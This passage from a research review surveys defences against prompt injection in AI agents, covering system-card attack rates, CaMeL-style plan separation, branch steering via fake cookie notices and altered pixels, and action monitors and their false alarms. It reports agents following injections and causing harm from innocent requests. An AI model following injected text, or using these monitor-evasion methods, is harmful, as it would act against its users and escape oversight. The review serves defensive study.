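| Claude Opus 5 | 0.18% (1) | 0.18% (1) | 2.09% (7) | 0% (0) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.25% (4) | 1.46% (4) | 0.28% (2) | 0% (0) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.50% (6) | 1.93% (5) | 6.04% (18) | 0.09% (1) |

The probes check tool results for injections before the model acts on them. Auto mode adds a second classifier, which can block a dangerous action. The zeros in the last column reflect these safeguards as well as training. Without safeguards, attacks on Opus 5 with thinking succeeded at least once in 11 of the 129 browser scenarios in the July card. With auto mode on, the success rate was zero across all 129, which The Decoder cited when it suggested that Opus 5 might have solved prompt injection in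 browsers.

No attack succeeded in the 110 scenarios, but even if these are a fair sample of what an agent encounters, the true success rate could be as high as 2.7 per cent of scenarios, at 95 per cent confidence. The browser attacks were not adapted to the newer models or to auto mode.

Protection also depends on whether thinking is turned on. Gray Swan found that some runs of the newest Claude models labelled "without thinking" in earlier cards had in fact used thinking. For Opus 5 in computer use, the July card gave an attack success rate of 0.39 per cent without thinking. The corrected rate was 3.57 per cent, about 20 times the rate with thinking. An operator who turns thinking off to save money could lose much of the protection.

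The table describes a model one version old. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, and Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that its card also covers prompt injection. For Google's Gemini 4 Argon, Kurakin and colleagues' test with cooperating attackers, described earlier, is more demanding than a fixed list of attacks. PromptArmor, a security company that shares its name with the detector described earlier, presents its *FrontierBreach* as the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. The company sells protection against such attacks, but one success is enough to show that the model is not immune.

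### From text to images

Meta SecAlign and Wallace and colleagues' hierarchy used text training examples. The training may carry over to images, because the projector turns a picture into vectors in the same sequence as the words. If the model represents a command printed in an image much as it represents one typed in its data, it may have learned to ignore the printed command too.

However, the text training relies on role tags, which cannot separate the parts of a single image. A computer-use agent also has to act on much of what it sees, such as "enter the code we sent you" on a genuine login page.

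The September card provides the closest evidence. After 15 attempts from the Gray Swan set, attacks on Fable 5.1 had succeeded in 4.1 per cent of cases in computer use through a graphical interface, compared with 0.3 per cent in coding and 0.0 per cent in other tool use. The Shade results for Sonnet 5 show the same pattern, with 0.3 per cent of attempts succeeding in coding and 2.25 per cent in computer use. Screens seem harder to defend, but the scenarios and attacks differed between settings, so the picture format may not be the cause. Sonnet 5 was also the most resistant of the four models in the browser test, where some attacks arrived through screenshots and others through page text.

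A better experiment would test a model before and after text-only training, giving it the same injection as text and as an image in the same task. If training cut the injection's success rate by a similar factor in both formats, that would be good evidence that the training transfers from text to images. None of the system-card results separates the two formats this way.

Text-only training is unlikely to help against adversarial perturbations. These need no instruction and work mainly through the vision encoder, which text-only training does not involve.

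### Whether training could be enough

Training works on tasks whose steps depend on what the agent reads. Designs that fix the plan in advance handle these tasks badly. Training can also use the model's understanding of context, so the agent can follow the payment terms on an invoice and ignore an order to email the customer list.

Progress has also been fast. In Anthropic's July browser test, without safeguards, 31.5 per cent of attack attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 with thinking and 3.7 per cent against its successor. Perfect resistance may not be necessary if attacks become too expensive to be worthwhile. OpenAI says it wants people to trust an agent as they would a competent, security-aware colleague. Companies already let such colleagues make payments, even though fraudsters sometimes deceive them.

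Human colleagues do not all make the same mistake, but Anthropic points out that one successful email sent to a thousand inboxes can compromise every agent that summarises it.

The more serious objection is that a low success rate applies only to the attacks tested, and a better attacker can quickly raise it. In September, Anthropic reported coding results for two versions of Shade on the same 40 scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. Gray Swan had trained the newer version for longer and on more varied attacks.

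| Model, with thinking | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |

Sonnet 5 had seemed almost immune, with successful attacks in 7 of the 40 scenarios, but the stronger attacker succeeded in 36. Even with probes, the stronger attacker succeeded at least once in 35 or more scenarios against every model in the table. Anthropic regards this as a stress test, because Gray Swan trained the attacker on the test scenarios and real attackers rarely get 200 attempts unnoticed. The 90.93 per cent figure should therefore not be read as a forecast, but this does not make the 2.68 per cent figure more trustworthy, because it came from an attacker with the same advantages but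 less training.

Fable 5.1's own record is better than the table suggests. In its stronger test, no attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. All the successful attacks came through the older model, which took over about 64 per cent of requests. But the classifier chose which requests went to the older model, so those left for Fable 5.1 may have contained weaker attacks. Either model may answer a user, so the older model's failures are also failures of the product.

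OpenAI does not expect training to eliminate prompt injection. In its account of the Atlas work, it writes that the problem, like online scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and that its nature makes deterministic guarantees difficult. OpenAI advises users to keep the agent logged out of accounts it does not need, give it specific tasks, and check what it is about to do before confirming a purchase or an email.

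An agent that perfectly obeyed its user could still be deceived by false claims. Anthropic's behavioural tests found that Mythos 5.1, which is Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5, although Fable 5.1 resisted the Gray Swan attacks better than Opus 5 did. The behavioural tests did not cover injections, but the results suggest that ignoring a stranger's commands and doubting a stranger's claims are separate skills.

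## Separating planning from perception

Even after training, a single model both reads untrusted documents and decides what to do next. Another approach splits these jobs between two models. The planner works from the user's request and never sees outside content, while a quarantined model reads that content but cannot change the plan. An injection can then completely compromise the quarantined model without reaching the planner.

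### Two models and a controller

Willison (2023) proposed this design in the blog post *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools. A quarantined model has no tools, and the design assumes an attacker could take control of it at any moment. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes material between them.

Suppose a clerk asks the accounts assistant to pay the latest invoice. The privileged model requests the invoice, and the controller fetches it, stores it as VAR1 and returns only that name. The privileged model then requests the amount in VAR1. The controller passes this request and the invoice to the quarantined model and stores the answer as VAR2. The privileged model issues a command to pay VAR2 without receiving the number itself. If the invoice also contains an instruction to email the customer list, that instruction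 never reaches a model that can send email.

Willison allows one exception. If the quarantined model must choose from a fixed list of categories, the controller can check that its answer is on the list and pass it on. Free text must stay hidden because it could carry another injection.

Willison himself called the solution "pretty bad". It complicates the software, and a single programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model removes the protection. Users can also remove it by pasting an attacker's text into their request. A photograph that a clerk uploads to the accounts assistant should therefore go to the quarantined model, even though the clerk's typed message goes to the planner.

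### CaMeL: the plan as a program

In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out a gap in this design and proposed a successor, CaMeL. Willison (2025) describes their example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document and says that its name and Bob's email address are in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps. But the quarantined model has to find the address in the notes, so an attacker who can add text there can make it return a different one. The assistant then follows the plan exactly and sends the document to the attacker.

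CaMeL's planner writes the whole plan as a program in a restricted version of Python before the agent reads any outside content. A custom interpreter runs the program and tags each value with where it came from and who may read it. These tags, called capabilities, carry over to anything computed from the value. In the example, the tags would show that the address came from the notes, and a rule could require the user's approval before the agent sends email to an address from an untrusted source.

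Somebody has to write and maintain these rules, which the DeepMind researchers give as one reason why prompt injection is "not fully solved". They also worry that users will face so many approval requests that they start approving everything. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) criticises the choice of Python because the types of its values are not fixed in advance and errors can redirect a program. Both features make it harder to prove where information will flow.

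### Fides: planning one step at a time

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Fides, a Microsoft system that chooses one step at a time instead of writing a full plan. Every piece of data has a trust label and a confidentiality label, and combined data takes the strictest label of each kind. When a tool returns something less trusted than what the planner has seen so far, Fides stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.

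The planner can have a quarantined model examine the variable and give an answer of a fixed type. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information and a choice among eight options carries three, so neither can contain an injected instruction. A rule can therefore allow the planner to act on such an answer, although the answer may still be false.

Fides also lets the planner open a variable and read it. The software then treats everything the planner decides afterwards as untrusted, and the rules block consequential actions such as payments. Costa and colleagues tested the system with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, using one fixed attack:

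| Design | Successful injections, all tasks | Banking tasks completed, no attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no rules | 152 | 98.8% |
| Fides, no rules | 21 | 65.0% |
| Ordinary agent with rules | 0 | 37.5% |
| Fides with rules | 0 | 52.5% |

The injection counts exclude cases the researchers considered harmless or wrongly scored. Without rules, the planner could open a variable and continue, which explains the 21 successes. The zero counts are better evidence than a detector's perfect score on a fixed attack, because the rules block an untrusted payment however the attacker words the injection.

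The banking results suffered because many of those tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if the same sequence of tool calls solves it whatever the data contain. "Pay the amount on this invoice to the supplier's stored account" is data-independent, while "Do whatever the supplier's letter asks" is data-dependent because the steps depend on what the letter says. Costa and colleagues classify 43.8 per cent of the banking tasks as data-dependent, compared with 5.0 per cent of those in the office suite.

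### Why outside content cannot change the plan

The security argument for writing the plan in advance has four premises. Let u be the user's request, T the descriptions of the available tools, d the outside content, and Π the plan.

1. The planner receives only u and T, and the attacker controls neither.
2. The planner finishes Π before the agent reads d.
3. The interpreter runs only the steps in Π, in the order and under the conditions written there.
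4. The quarantined model can only return values, and the interpreter never runs a returned value as an instruction.

The first two premises mean that the plan depends on trusted input alone:

Π = P(u, T)

Here P is the planner. The formula does not include d, so changing a web page or an invoice cannot change the plan. The other two premises ensure that everything the agent does is a step in that plan. Outside content therefore cannot add, remove or reorder steps, a property called control-flow integrity.

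The argument does not require either model to resist injections. Even if the quarantined model obeys every instruction it reads, the plan stays the same. Rewording or repeating the attack does not help the attacker add a step.

The premises can fail in practice. Text that a user pastes from a stranger's email violates the first, as does a tool description from a malicious provider. Fides does not satisfy the second because it plans as it goes. Its security therefore depends on what its software lets the planner read and do. A bug in the interpreter could violate the third or fourth.

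### Why the values remain exposed

The quarantined model supplies some of the values used in a plan's steps. Suppose the plan contains the step pay(account, amount), and the quarantined model reads the amount from the invoice. The amount can then vary with the invoice even though the step is fixed. If an attacker can make the model read €1,840 as €18,400, the assistant will follow its plan and overpay.

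Data-flow security means that outside content cannot corrupt these values or the conditions that determine which steps run. The four premises do not imply this, because they allow the quarantined model to return anything, including whatever the attacker wants.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) formalizes this gap with computer-checked proofs. Dongol compares each agent with a reference agent that runs the same plan but whose model never obeys an injection. The agent is secure if it reveals to an attacker only private facts that the reference agent could also reveal. This definition covers leaks, not misdirected payments, but it applies to the same weakness.

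One of the plans is to read a user's private notes and an attacker's email, have the quarantined model write a reply based on both, and send the reply to the attacker. An injection cannot add a step, but it can make the model quote the notes in the reply. Dongol then adds tags like CaMeL's, which mark the reply as private because it is based partly on the notes, so the software blocks it. This version is secure however the quarantined model behaves, but it also blocks legitimate replies.

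Tags on values can also miss information that leaks through which step the plan takes. In another of Dongol's examples, the plan sends the attacker a 1 or a 0, depending on the quarantined model's answer. Both numbers are public, so either message passes the check. But an injection can make the model base its answer on the private notes, and the attacker then learns one bit about them. CaMeL's strict mode, which Dongol does not model, is intended to prevent this by also tagging values according to the branch they depend on.

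### Why screens are harder

A tool such as send_email(to, subject, body) has a fixed meaning, so a rule can restrict the recipient. A computer-use agent mostly has actions such as click(x, y). The same click might open a preview or confirm a payment, depending on what is on the screen, so a system cannot enforce a rule about payments by checking the click alone.

The planner also has to prepare for screens it will never see. The bank's portal might open on the login page, or a cookie notice might cover the payment form. If the agent could encounter three different screens at each of ten steps, there would be 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible sequences. But a plan can deal with an unexpected screen and then return to the main path, so about 30 branches would be enough, provided the planner includes the right ones.

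Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) make the same assumption in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, which also proposed the checks described earlier for comparing views of a page. They argue that the possible screens at any one step are predictable enough for a planner to list, even though the total number of possible screens has no practical limit.

### Observe, verify, act

Their system, CaMeL-NOVA, adapts CaMeL to computer use. Its planner writes each part of the plan as a cycle of observing the screen, verifying a prediction about it and acting. A short plan for the accounts assistant might look like this:

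```
invoice = read_photo("supplier name and amount due")
account = stored_account(invoice.supplier)

screen = describe_screen("What does the bank portal show?")
if matches(screen, "a cookie notice covers the page"):
    click(find("button that accepts cookies"))
    screen = describe_screen("What does the bank portal show?")

if matches(screen, "an empty payment form"):
    type(find("account field"), account)
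    type(find("amount field"), invoice.amount)
    click(find("confirm button"))
else:
    stop("Ask a clerk to look at the portal")
```

The planner writes the whole plan before the agent looks at the invoice or the portal. When the plan runs, quarantined models read the photograph, describe the screen, check whether the description matches a prediction and find the coordinates of buttons. Ordinary software looks up the stored account, chooses the branch, clicks and types.

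If the invoice contains an instruction to email the customer list, the agent does not follow it, because the plan has no step for sending email. The agent also ignores any new account number in the invoice, because the plan takes the account from the stored record. But the agent does enter a false amount in the payment form, and a false location for the confirm button could make its final click land on something else on the page.

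The verification step offers little protection against these errors. It compares a written description of the screen with the planner's prediction, without rechecking the screen itself. If an attacker has already corrupted the description, the comparison will confirm the false description. The step is mainly useful for catching unexpected results that no attacker caused, such as a page that failed to load.

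Real plans are much longer than this example. Foerster and colleagues compared the average CaMeL plan for text tools in AgentDojo with plans for OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks in ordinary desktop applications:

| Average per plan | Text tools | Screens, basic planner | Screens, CaMeL-NOVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 19.8 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 11.3 | 39.7 |
| Branches that depend on a model's answer | 1.9 | 7.9 | 24.2 |
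| Lines of code | 51.8 | 71.6 | 213.3 |

Roughly half the steps in a CaMeL-NOVA plan are fallbacks that go unused in a given run. To help the planner include them, the researchers added common routines to its standing instructions, such as closing cookie notices and retrying failed clicks. Given up to three attempts at each of 60 tasks, the agent solved 11 with the basic planner and 35 with CaMeL-NOVA.

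CaMeL-NOVA used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent on a set of 17 tasks. A version based on Fides used 29.6 times as many, because it calls the planner again at every step and sends it the full history. That version also needs a looser rule than the original Fides, since the planner has to receive yes-or-no answers to react to the screen. The number of these answers was limited, because enough of them could reveal everything the software was meant to hide. The Fides-based version solved 20 of the 60 tasks on the first attempt, compared with 25 for CaMeL-NOVA.

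### What the separation costs in completed tasks

Foerster and colleagues report that CaMeL-NOVA retains up to 57 per cent of a frontier model's performance and improves that of smaller open models by up to 19 per cent. Both figures look less impressive in detail:

| Tasks and perception model | Undefended, 1 attempt | CaMeL-NOVA, 1 attempt | Up to 3 attempts | Up to 5 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
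| 109 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 109 | 31 (28.4%) | 57 (52.3%) | 62 (56.9%) |
| 60 tasks, UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 60 | 25 (41.7%) | 35 (58.3%) | 39 (65.0%) |
| 339 tasks, UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 60 (17.7%) | 51 (15.0%) | 77 (22.7%) | not tested |

The 57 per cent figure means that the system solved, within five attempts, 62 of the 109 tasks that undefended Claude had solved in one. With a single attempt, the system solved 28.4 per cent. The researchers chose these tasks by running the undefended agent once, with a limit of 15 steps, and keeping its successes, so its score on them is 100 per cent by construction. Some of those successes were probably lucky, and a second undefended run would not repeat them all, so the single-attempt figure may exaggerate the loss in performance.

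The 19 per cent is the relative difference between success rates of 29.0 and 24.4 per cent on all 369 tasks. CaMeL-NOVA achieved the higher rate with up to three attempts per task, while undefended UI-TARS had one. Both rates include 30 tasks that the benchmark cannot score automatically and marks as successful by default. Without those tasks, and with one attempt per task, CaMeL-NOVA solved 51 and UI-TARS solved 60. CaMeL-NOVA also had a frontier model writing its plans, while UI-TARS had only a small model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of separating planning from perception.

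Retrying a task also depends on someone being able to recognise the successful attempt and discard the rest. That is reasonable when the task is changing a font, but the accounts assistant may already have sent the money in an attempt that later failed.

A fairer test uses the same model for both planning and perception. Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) ran one in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, using COBRA, a successor that also commits to a plan in advance. They allowed up to five attempts at each of 361 tasks from a version of OSWorld in which agents can also call tools. Claude Sonnet 5 completed 51.0 per cent of the tasks as an ordinary agent and 38.8 per cent when it filled both roles in COBRA. Kimi K2.5 completed 42.1 and 25.5 per cent. With the defence, Sonnet completed about a quarter fewer tasks and Kimi about two-fifths fewer.

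COBRA can also reduce the need for repeated attempts by generating five plans with different strategies and merging them into one before the agent starts. With GPT-5 as the planner and UI-TARS as the perception model, merging plans raised the number of tasks completed on the first attempt from 78 to 105, but roughly doubled the planner's token use.

### Branch steering

These plans need many branches to be workable, which also gives an attacker more branches to choose from. In a branch steering attack, the attacker uses false perceptions to lead the agent into a harmful branch of a valid plan. The attacker does not have to add an instruction, because the planner has already written the steps.

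Foerster and colleagues demonstrated this with fake cookie notices inside advertisements. When a plan runs its routine for closing cookie notices, the perception model finds the fake one and returns its coordinates. The interpreter then clicks on the advertisement and opens the attacker's site. The attack always worked when the plan's cookie routine closely resembled a standard example in the paper. The routine runs on each new page without tracking which page the agent should be on, so the attacker can also place the fake notice on a later page that the agent visits.

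The standing instructions about cookie notices helped the agent finish its tasks, but they put the same predictable step into nearly every browsing plan.

How much harm an attacker can do depends on what the plan contains. Redirecting the agent to another site takes one false perception. Foerster and colleagues argue that an attacker can steal money only if the plan already includes a transfer and the agent has at least two false perceptions that fit together, such as a wrong recipient and a matching confirm button. The accounts assistant's plans always include a transfer, so they always meet the first condition. If a plan took the account number from the invoice, one false reading would be enough to misdirect the payment. The example plan above avoids that by using the stored account, but a single false reading could still change the amount.

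### Checks that failed to stop it

Foerster and colleagues tried the two checks described earlier against these attacks. The DOM check ran alone, while the second-model check added a model from another vendor. Because an HTML5 banner can evade the DOM check, the researchers tested that check on simple banners, which contain only an image and a link, and the second-model check on HTML5 banners:

| Check | Fake notices flagged | Harmless tasks flagged | Tokens, relative to no defence |
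|---|---|---|---|
| DOM check | 6 of 10 | 4 of 17 | 5.0 times |
| Second-model check | 5 of 10 | 3 of 17 | 6.6 times |

Almost all the false alarms came from genuine cookie notices that the checking models misclassified as fake. The samples are small, but they suggest that stricter checks would interrupt a lot of ordinary browsing. More promisingly, some attacks failed because the plan specified a button, which a simple banner cannot contain. Narrower requests may therefore limit what attackers can do.

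Changing the pixels of a banner defeated even the stronger check. In the demonstration, the user wanted to browse the natural products section of a medicines website. The altered banner, at the top of the page, caused UI-TARS to click a link to a particular drug instead and output the explanation that the drug was a natural product. The link was genuine and outside the banner. The second model did not flag the click because it received a normal-looking page and a plausible reason.

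That check relies on the two models disagreeing when one is wrong. The researchers computed the perturbation to produce an answer the second model would accept, so there was no disagreement to detect. They had full access to UI-TARS and showed the attack on one page, so the result is evidence that the check can fail but doesn't establish how often it would.

### Attacks and defences since CaMeL-NOVA

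Zingrillo and colleagues measured branch steering more systematically with STEER-Bench, which includes bank transfers, warehouse orders and changes to medicine doses. Separating the planner made almost no difference, as attacks succeeded in 65 of 74 configurations against CaMeL-NOVA and 67 against an ordinary agent, with one run of each. But CaMeL-NOVA stopped all 51 injection attacks from another benchmark, OS-Harm, that tried to make the agent do something outside its plan.

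In the part of STEER-Bench meant to test control-flow integrity, attacks succeeded against CaMeL-NOVA in 89 per cent of runs. This does not necessarily contradict the guarantee, because the benchmark scores harmful outcomes, not whether the agent left its plan. Control-flow integrity fixes which clicks the plan contains but not their effects, so the likely explanation is that a planned click did something the planner did not intend.

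COBRA attaches limits to each branch before the agent starts, and software checks the resulting web requests and tool calls against them. None of the 199 attack runs in STEER-Bench succeeded against it, and it blocked legitimate actions in 4 of 138 harmless runs. Its planner is also meant to ask the user when the request leaves out a critical value and names no source the plan can trust. It did so in 20 of 22 such cases, for example when the user wanted an order sent to a saved delivery address but did not give the address.

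These limits do not show whether a branch's condition is true. When a user wants to buy an item only if it costs less than €50, an attacker's review on the same page might display a false price. If the checkout request contains an item number but no total, software that inspects the request cannot catch the error.

An agent can also avoid the screen altogether. *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (2026) points out that a misled perception model can make a planned click hit the wrong target even when the program is unchanged. It proposes plans that call websites' trusted programming interfaces instead of clicking. The accounts assistant could order a payment directly if its bank offered such an interface, and a fake button could not divert the payment. The assistant would still need a model to read the amount from the photographed invoice.

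## Checking and limiting the agent's actions

Even a plan fixed in advance can include a click with an unintended effect. As a last defence, developers can add a monitor or a limit that applies just before an action takes effect. A monitor is a separate program or model that checks whether a proposed action serves the user's request and can stop it. A limit makes some actions impossible, regardless of the result of any such check.

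Let a be the proposed action, u the user's request and o the information the monitor receives about the situation. The monitor computes

M(a, u, o) = allow or block

A limit is a fixed set of permitted actions, and software refuses any action outside it. An attacker who can influence what the agent observes, such as the text on a web page or an invoice, may be able to change the monitor's verdict. But the attacker cannot add an action to the permitted set this way, because the set does not depend on what the agent observes.

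A limit does not prevent harmful actions that it allows, such as paying an approved supplier €18,400 instead of €1,840. A monitor might flag the amount as suspicious.

### How four monitors work

*AgentSentinel* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) monitors the operating system, tracing the processes an agent starts, the files it touches and the network connections it opens. When it detects a sensitive operation, it suspends the process for an audit, then resumes or terminates it. The audit uses fixed rules for some cases and, for others, a language model that compares the operation with the task so far. This method can reveal effects missing from the agent's own records, because a single tool call may start several hidden processes. The researchers wrote 60 attack scenarios, which succeeded 87 per cent of the time on average against four undefended models. AgentSentinel's average defence rate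 was 79.6 per cent, so about one attack in five still got through.

*OS-Sentinel* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combines a rule checker with a vision-language model for agents that operate Android phones. After each step, the rule checker computes a short code, called a hash, from the size, owner and modification time of system files. If the hash changes, something has altered those files. The checker also searches the screen for sensitive words and patterns, such as card numbers. The vision-language model separately judges the screenshots and the agent's actions. In the standard setting, an alarm from either part marks the run as unsafe.

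*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tries to predict harm that appears only later. In its example, an agent changes a computer's main version of Python to get one project running, which can break other software that depends on the old version. Before each action, SafePred gives a language model the task, the plan, the recent steps, a list of safety policies and usually the accessibility tree. The model predicts the action's immediate effects and how it will affect the rest of the task. If the predicted risk is too high, the agent has to propose another action, using the model's explanation as guidance.

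With GPT-4o as the agent and Qwen3-Max as the predictor, the agent followed the safety policies in 97.6 per cent of tasks on WASP, a set of injection attacks on web agents, up from 54.8 per cent. On OS-Harm, which also includes mistakes that no attacker caused, the share rose from 87 to 99 per cent. The agent also completed more tasks in both tests, probably because the guidance helped it escape repetitive loops.

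In-context defence adds a few worked examples to the agent's input instead of using a separate monitor. In *In-Context Defense in Computer Agents*, Yang, Ci and Shou (2025) include some examples with a deceptive element on the screen and some without. The examples teach the agent to list anything risky or distracting before it plans its next action. The defence worked less well when the agent planned first.

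For an agent built on GPT-4o, this cut the success rate of pop-up attacks from 58.3 to 5.1 per cent. Telling the agent to ignore pop-ups barely helped, because it would reason that a pop-up was a legitimate link. But the researchers chose the examples to match the attacks they tested. In the adaptive tests described earlier, pop-ups succeeded in 69.8 per cent of runs against a small model that had similar examples.

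### False alarms and delay

Sun, Liu and colleagues tested OS-Sentinel on 102 safe and 102 unsafe runs, and report accuracy and F1 but no false-positive rate. Because the two groups are equal in size, accuracy equals (1 + r − f) / 2, where r is the share of unsafe runs found and f is the false-positive rate, the share of safe runs flagged. F1 also depends on r and f, through the formula given earlier for BrowseSafe-Guard.

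The best version, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, had an accuracy of 71.7 per cent and an F1 score of 73.0 out of 100. These scores imply that it found about 77 per cent of the unsafe runs but also flagged about 33 per cent of the safe ones. With GPT-4o as the judge, it flagged more than half of the safe runs. By the same calculation, requiring both parts to agree would cut the false alarm rate to about 5 per cent with the Claude judge, but it would find fewer than 40 per cent of the unsafe runs.

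The rules cause many false alarms. In one case, the user asked the agent to clear an app's cache, and the checker treated the resulting file changes as destructive. An accounts assistant would also trigger false alarms, because bank details appear on almost every screen it uses.

The results for stopping an agent during a run are weaker. The researchers scored how closely each alarm matched the first unsafe step, and the best version scored 31.4 out of 100. A monitor that never raised an alarm would score 50, because the scoring rule counts every safe run without an alarm as a complete success.

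SafePred wrongly flagged 4.5 per cent of safe actions. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm over 20 safe actions would be 60 per cent. A false alarm does limited harm because the agent can propose another action and continue. SafePred almost tripled average latency, from 78.5 to 232.6 in the paper's units, and used 1.9 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. OS-Sentinel is much faster, averaging 66 milliseconds per check.

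Many tools time out after a fixed period, so a slow audit by AgentSentinel can make a harmless tool call fail. AgentSentinel therefore limits how long each audit can take and records which operations it has already approved. Some approvals apply to any task and others only to the current one.

A later test casts doubt on how well prediction works outside SafePred's own benchmarks. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, used SafePred's style of prediction with four newer models. In one setting, the agent could consult the prediction but ignore it. In the stricter setting, a bad prediction blocked the action. The table shows scores out of 100 on digital office tasks, with no prediction and with the stricter setting:

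| Model | Safety, no prediction | Safety, with blocking | Task completion, no prediction | Task completion, with blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.5 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

Blocking improved safety for all four models on these tasks but used 6.3 times as many tokens as running without predictions. On simulated household tasks, the share of runs that were both successful and confirmed safe rose for Gemini and fell for the other three. Optional predictions were less useful and lowered the safety score of two models on the office tasks.

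The predictions were also unreliable. They missed many risky cases and became less accurate further into the future, where SafePred is supposed to have its main advantage. Some of the safety gains remained even when Zhao and colleagues deliberately corrupted the predictions. This suggests that part of the benefit came from making the agent reconsider, regardless of the prediction.

### When the monitor receives the same screen

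Suppose an attack deceives the agent with probability P(A), and deceives the monitor with probability P(M | A) in the cases where the agent is already deceived. The chance that the attack gets past both is

P(A) · P(M | A)

If the attack deceives the agent 20 per cent of the time and the monitor 10 per cent of the time, independently, it succeeds 2 per cent of the time. If every image that deceives the agent also deceives the monitor, it succeeds 20 per cent of the time, and the monitor adds nothing. The result depends on what information the two share:

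| Monitor | Information it receives | What an attacker might influence |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSentinel | Operating system events and the task so far | Outside text that has entered the task record |
| OS-Sentinel | File records, screenshots and visible text | Screenshots and visible text |
| SafePred | Accessibility tree, plan and recent steps | Page text in the tree |
| In-context defence | The same input as the agent | Everything the agent reads |

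Using the same model twice can still help, because models often follow injections that they would recognise if asked, as the BrowseSafe++ tests showed. Perception errors are harder to fix this way. A monitor will not necessarily correct a misread screenshot by reasoning for longer. If the accounts assistant reads a 1 as a 7 in a blurred photograph, a second model may make the same mistake. Altered pixels can also deceive two models at once, as the attack on CaMeL-NOVA's second-model check showed.

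Comparing what the agent read with information from another source is safer. Software can check whether the account number matches the one stored for the supplier. If none is stored, software can verify the two check digits in a European account number, which reveals any single misread digit. This check would not expose an attacker's account number, because that number is also valid.

Monitors that avoid the screen can also miss harmful actions. OS-Sentinel's file check would not detect a payment to the wrong account, because the payment changes the bank's records, not the phone's system files. AgentSentinel's tracer might record much the same data for a fraudulent payment through the bank's website as for a genuine one, since both are encrypted connections to the same bank.

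### Harmful outcomes from harmless requests

A monitor that checks only whether an action serves the user's request will miss cases where the request itself leads to harm. *When Actions Go Off-Task*, a study of monitors for computer-use agents, defines a misaligned action as one that departs from the user's original intent, whether an attack or the agent's own error caused it. But if a clerk asks the accounts assistant to forward a supplier file to a new external accountant, and the file contains the password for the bank's portal, the assistant would expose the password by doing what the clerk asked.

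*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) introduces OS-Blind, a benchmark of 300 hand-written tasks, each with an innocent-sounding instruction. In 159 tasks, the danger is already in the environment, such as a phishing site or a deceptive pop-up. In the other 141, the agent causes the harm by carrying out the task, for example by sending confidential credentials to an outsider. Visiting a phishing site counts as harm only if the agent also does something like entering personal data.

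Each agent attempted every task three times, and a task counted as harmful if any attempt caused harm. By this measure, Claude Opus 4.5 caused harm in about half of the tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 73.0 per cent, and most of the other agents in more than 90 per cent. Counting the worst of three attempts raises these figures. For Sonnet, the share of individual attempts that caused harm could be anywhere between 24 and 73 per cent.

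Agents were much more likely to refuse when the researchers rewrote the same tasks as openly malicious requests. Ding and colleagues found that most refusals happened in the first few steps, and that agents rarely reconsidered once they had started. A monitor that examines every step could help, provided it also looks for harm the user did not foresee. Existing defences, including a safety prompt, gave only limited protection.

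Splitting the work between models made the problem worse. When one model planned the task and Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the steps, the share of harmful tasks rose to 92.7 per cent. The second model received only subtasks such as "attach this file", which revealed little about the overall purpose. For the same reason, a monitor needs to see the full request rather than only the individual steps.

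These tests used models from 2025, and newer ones may do better. A limit on the agent's actions does not depend on the model recognising the danger. If the mail server blocks files containing passwords from being sent outside the company, the accounts assistant cannot send this one, however reasonable the request sounds. But somebody has to think of that rule beforehand, and a filter has to recognise the password in the file.

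### Least privilege and sandboxes

The principle of least privilege is to give a program only the permissions its work requires. The accounts assistant needs to read invoices and prepare payments, but not to add payees, change passwords or email the customer list. The safest arrangement would be to give it a separate bank login that can't add payees or change passwords, so that the bank itself refuses those actions.

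Companies often let an agent use an employee's browser, where the employee is already logged in, so every click has the employee's full authority. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing Computer-Use Agents* that even a simple click can be high-risk if it confirms a destructive operation. Removing an agent's advanced tools therefore helps little if the agent can still click anything on the screen.

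Strict permissions can also block legitimate work. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) reports that Progent, the tool-restricting defence that held up in AutoDojo's adaptive tests, blocked 97.7 per cent of attacks but reduced utility to 69.2 per cent. Agent-Sentry, which derives its rules from records of the agent's earlier runs, blocked 95 to 97 per cent of attacks and kept 89 to 97 per cent of utility. Its developers ran this comparison on their own benchmark, which may favour their system. Still, rules learned from past runs could plausibly avoid blocking routine work.

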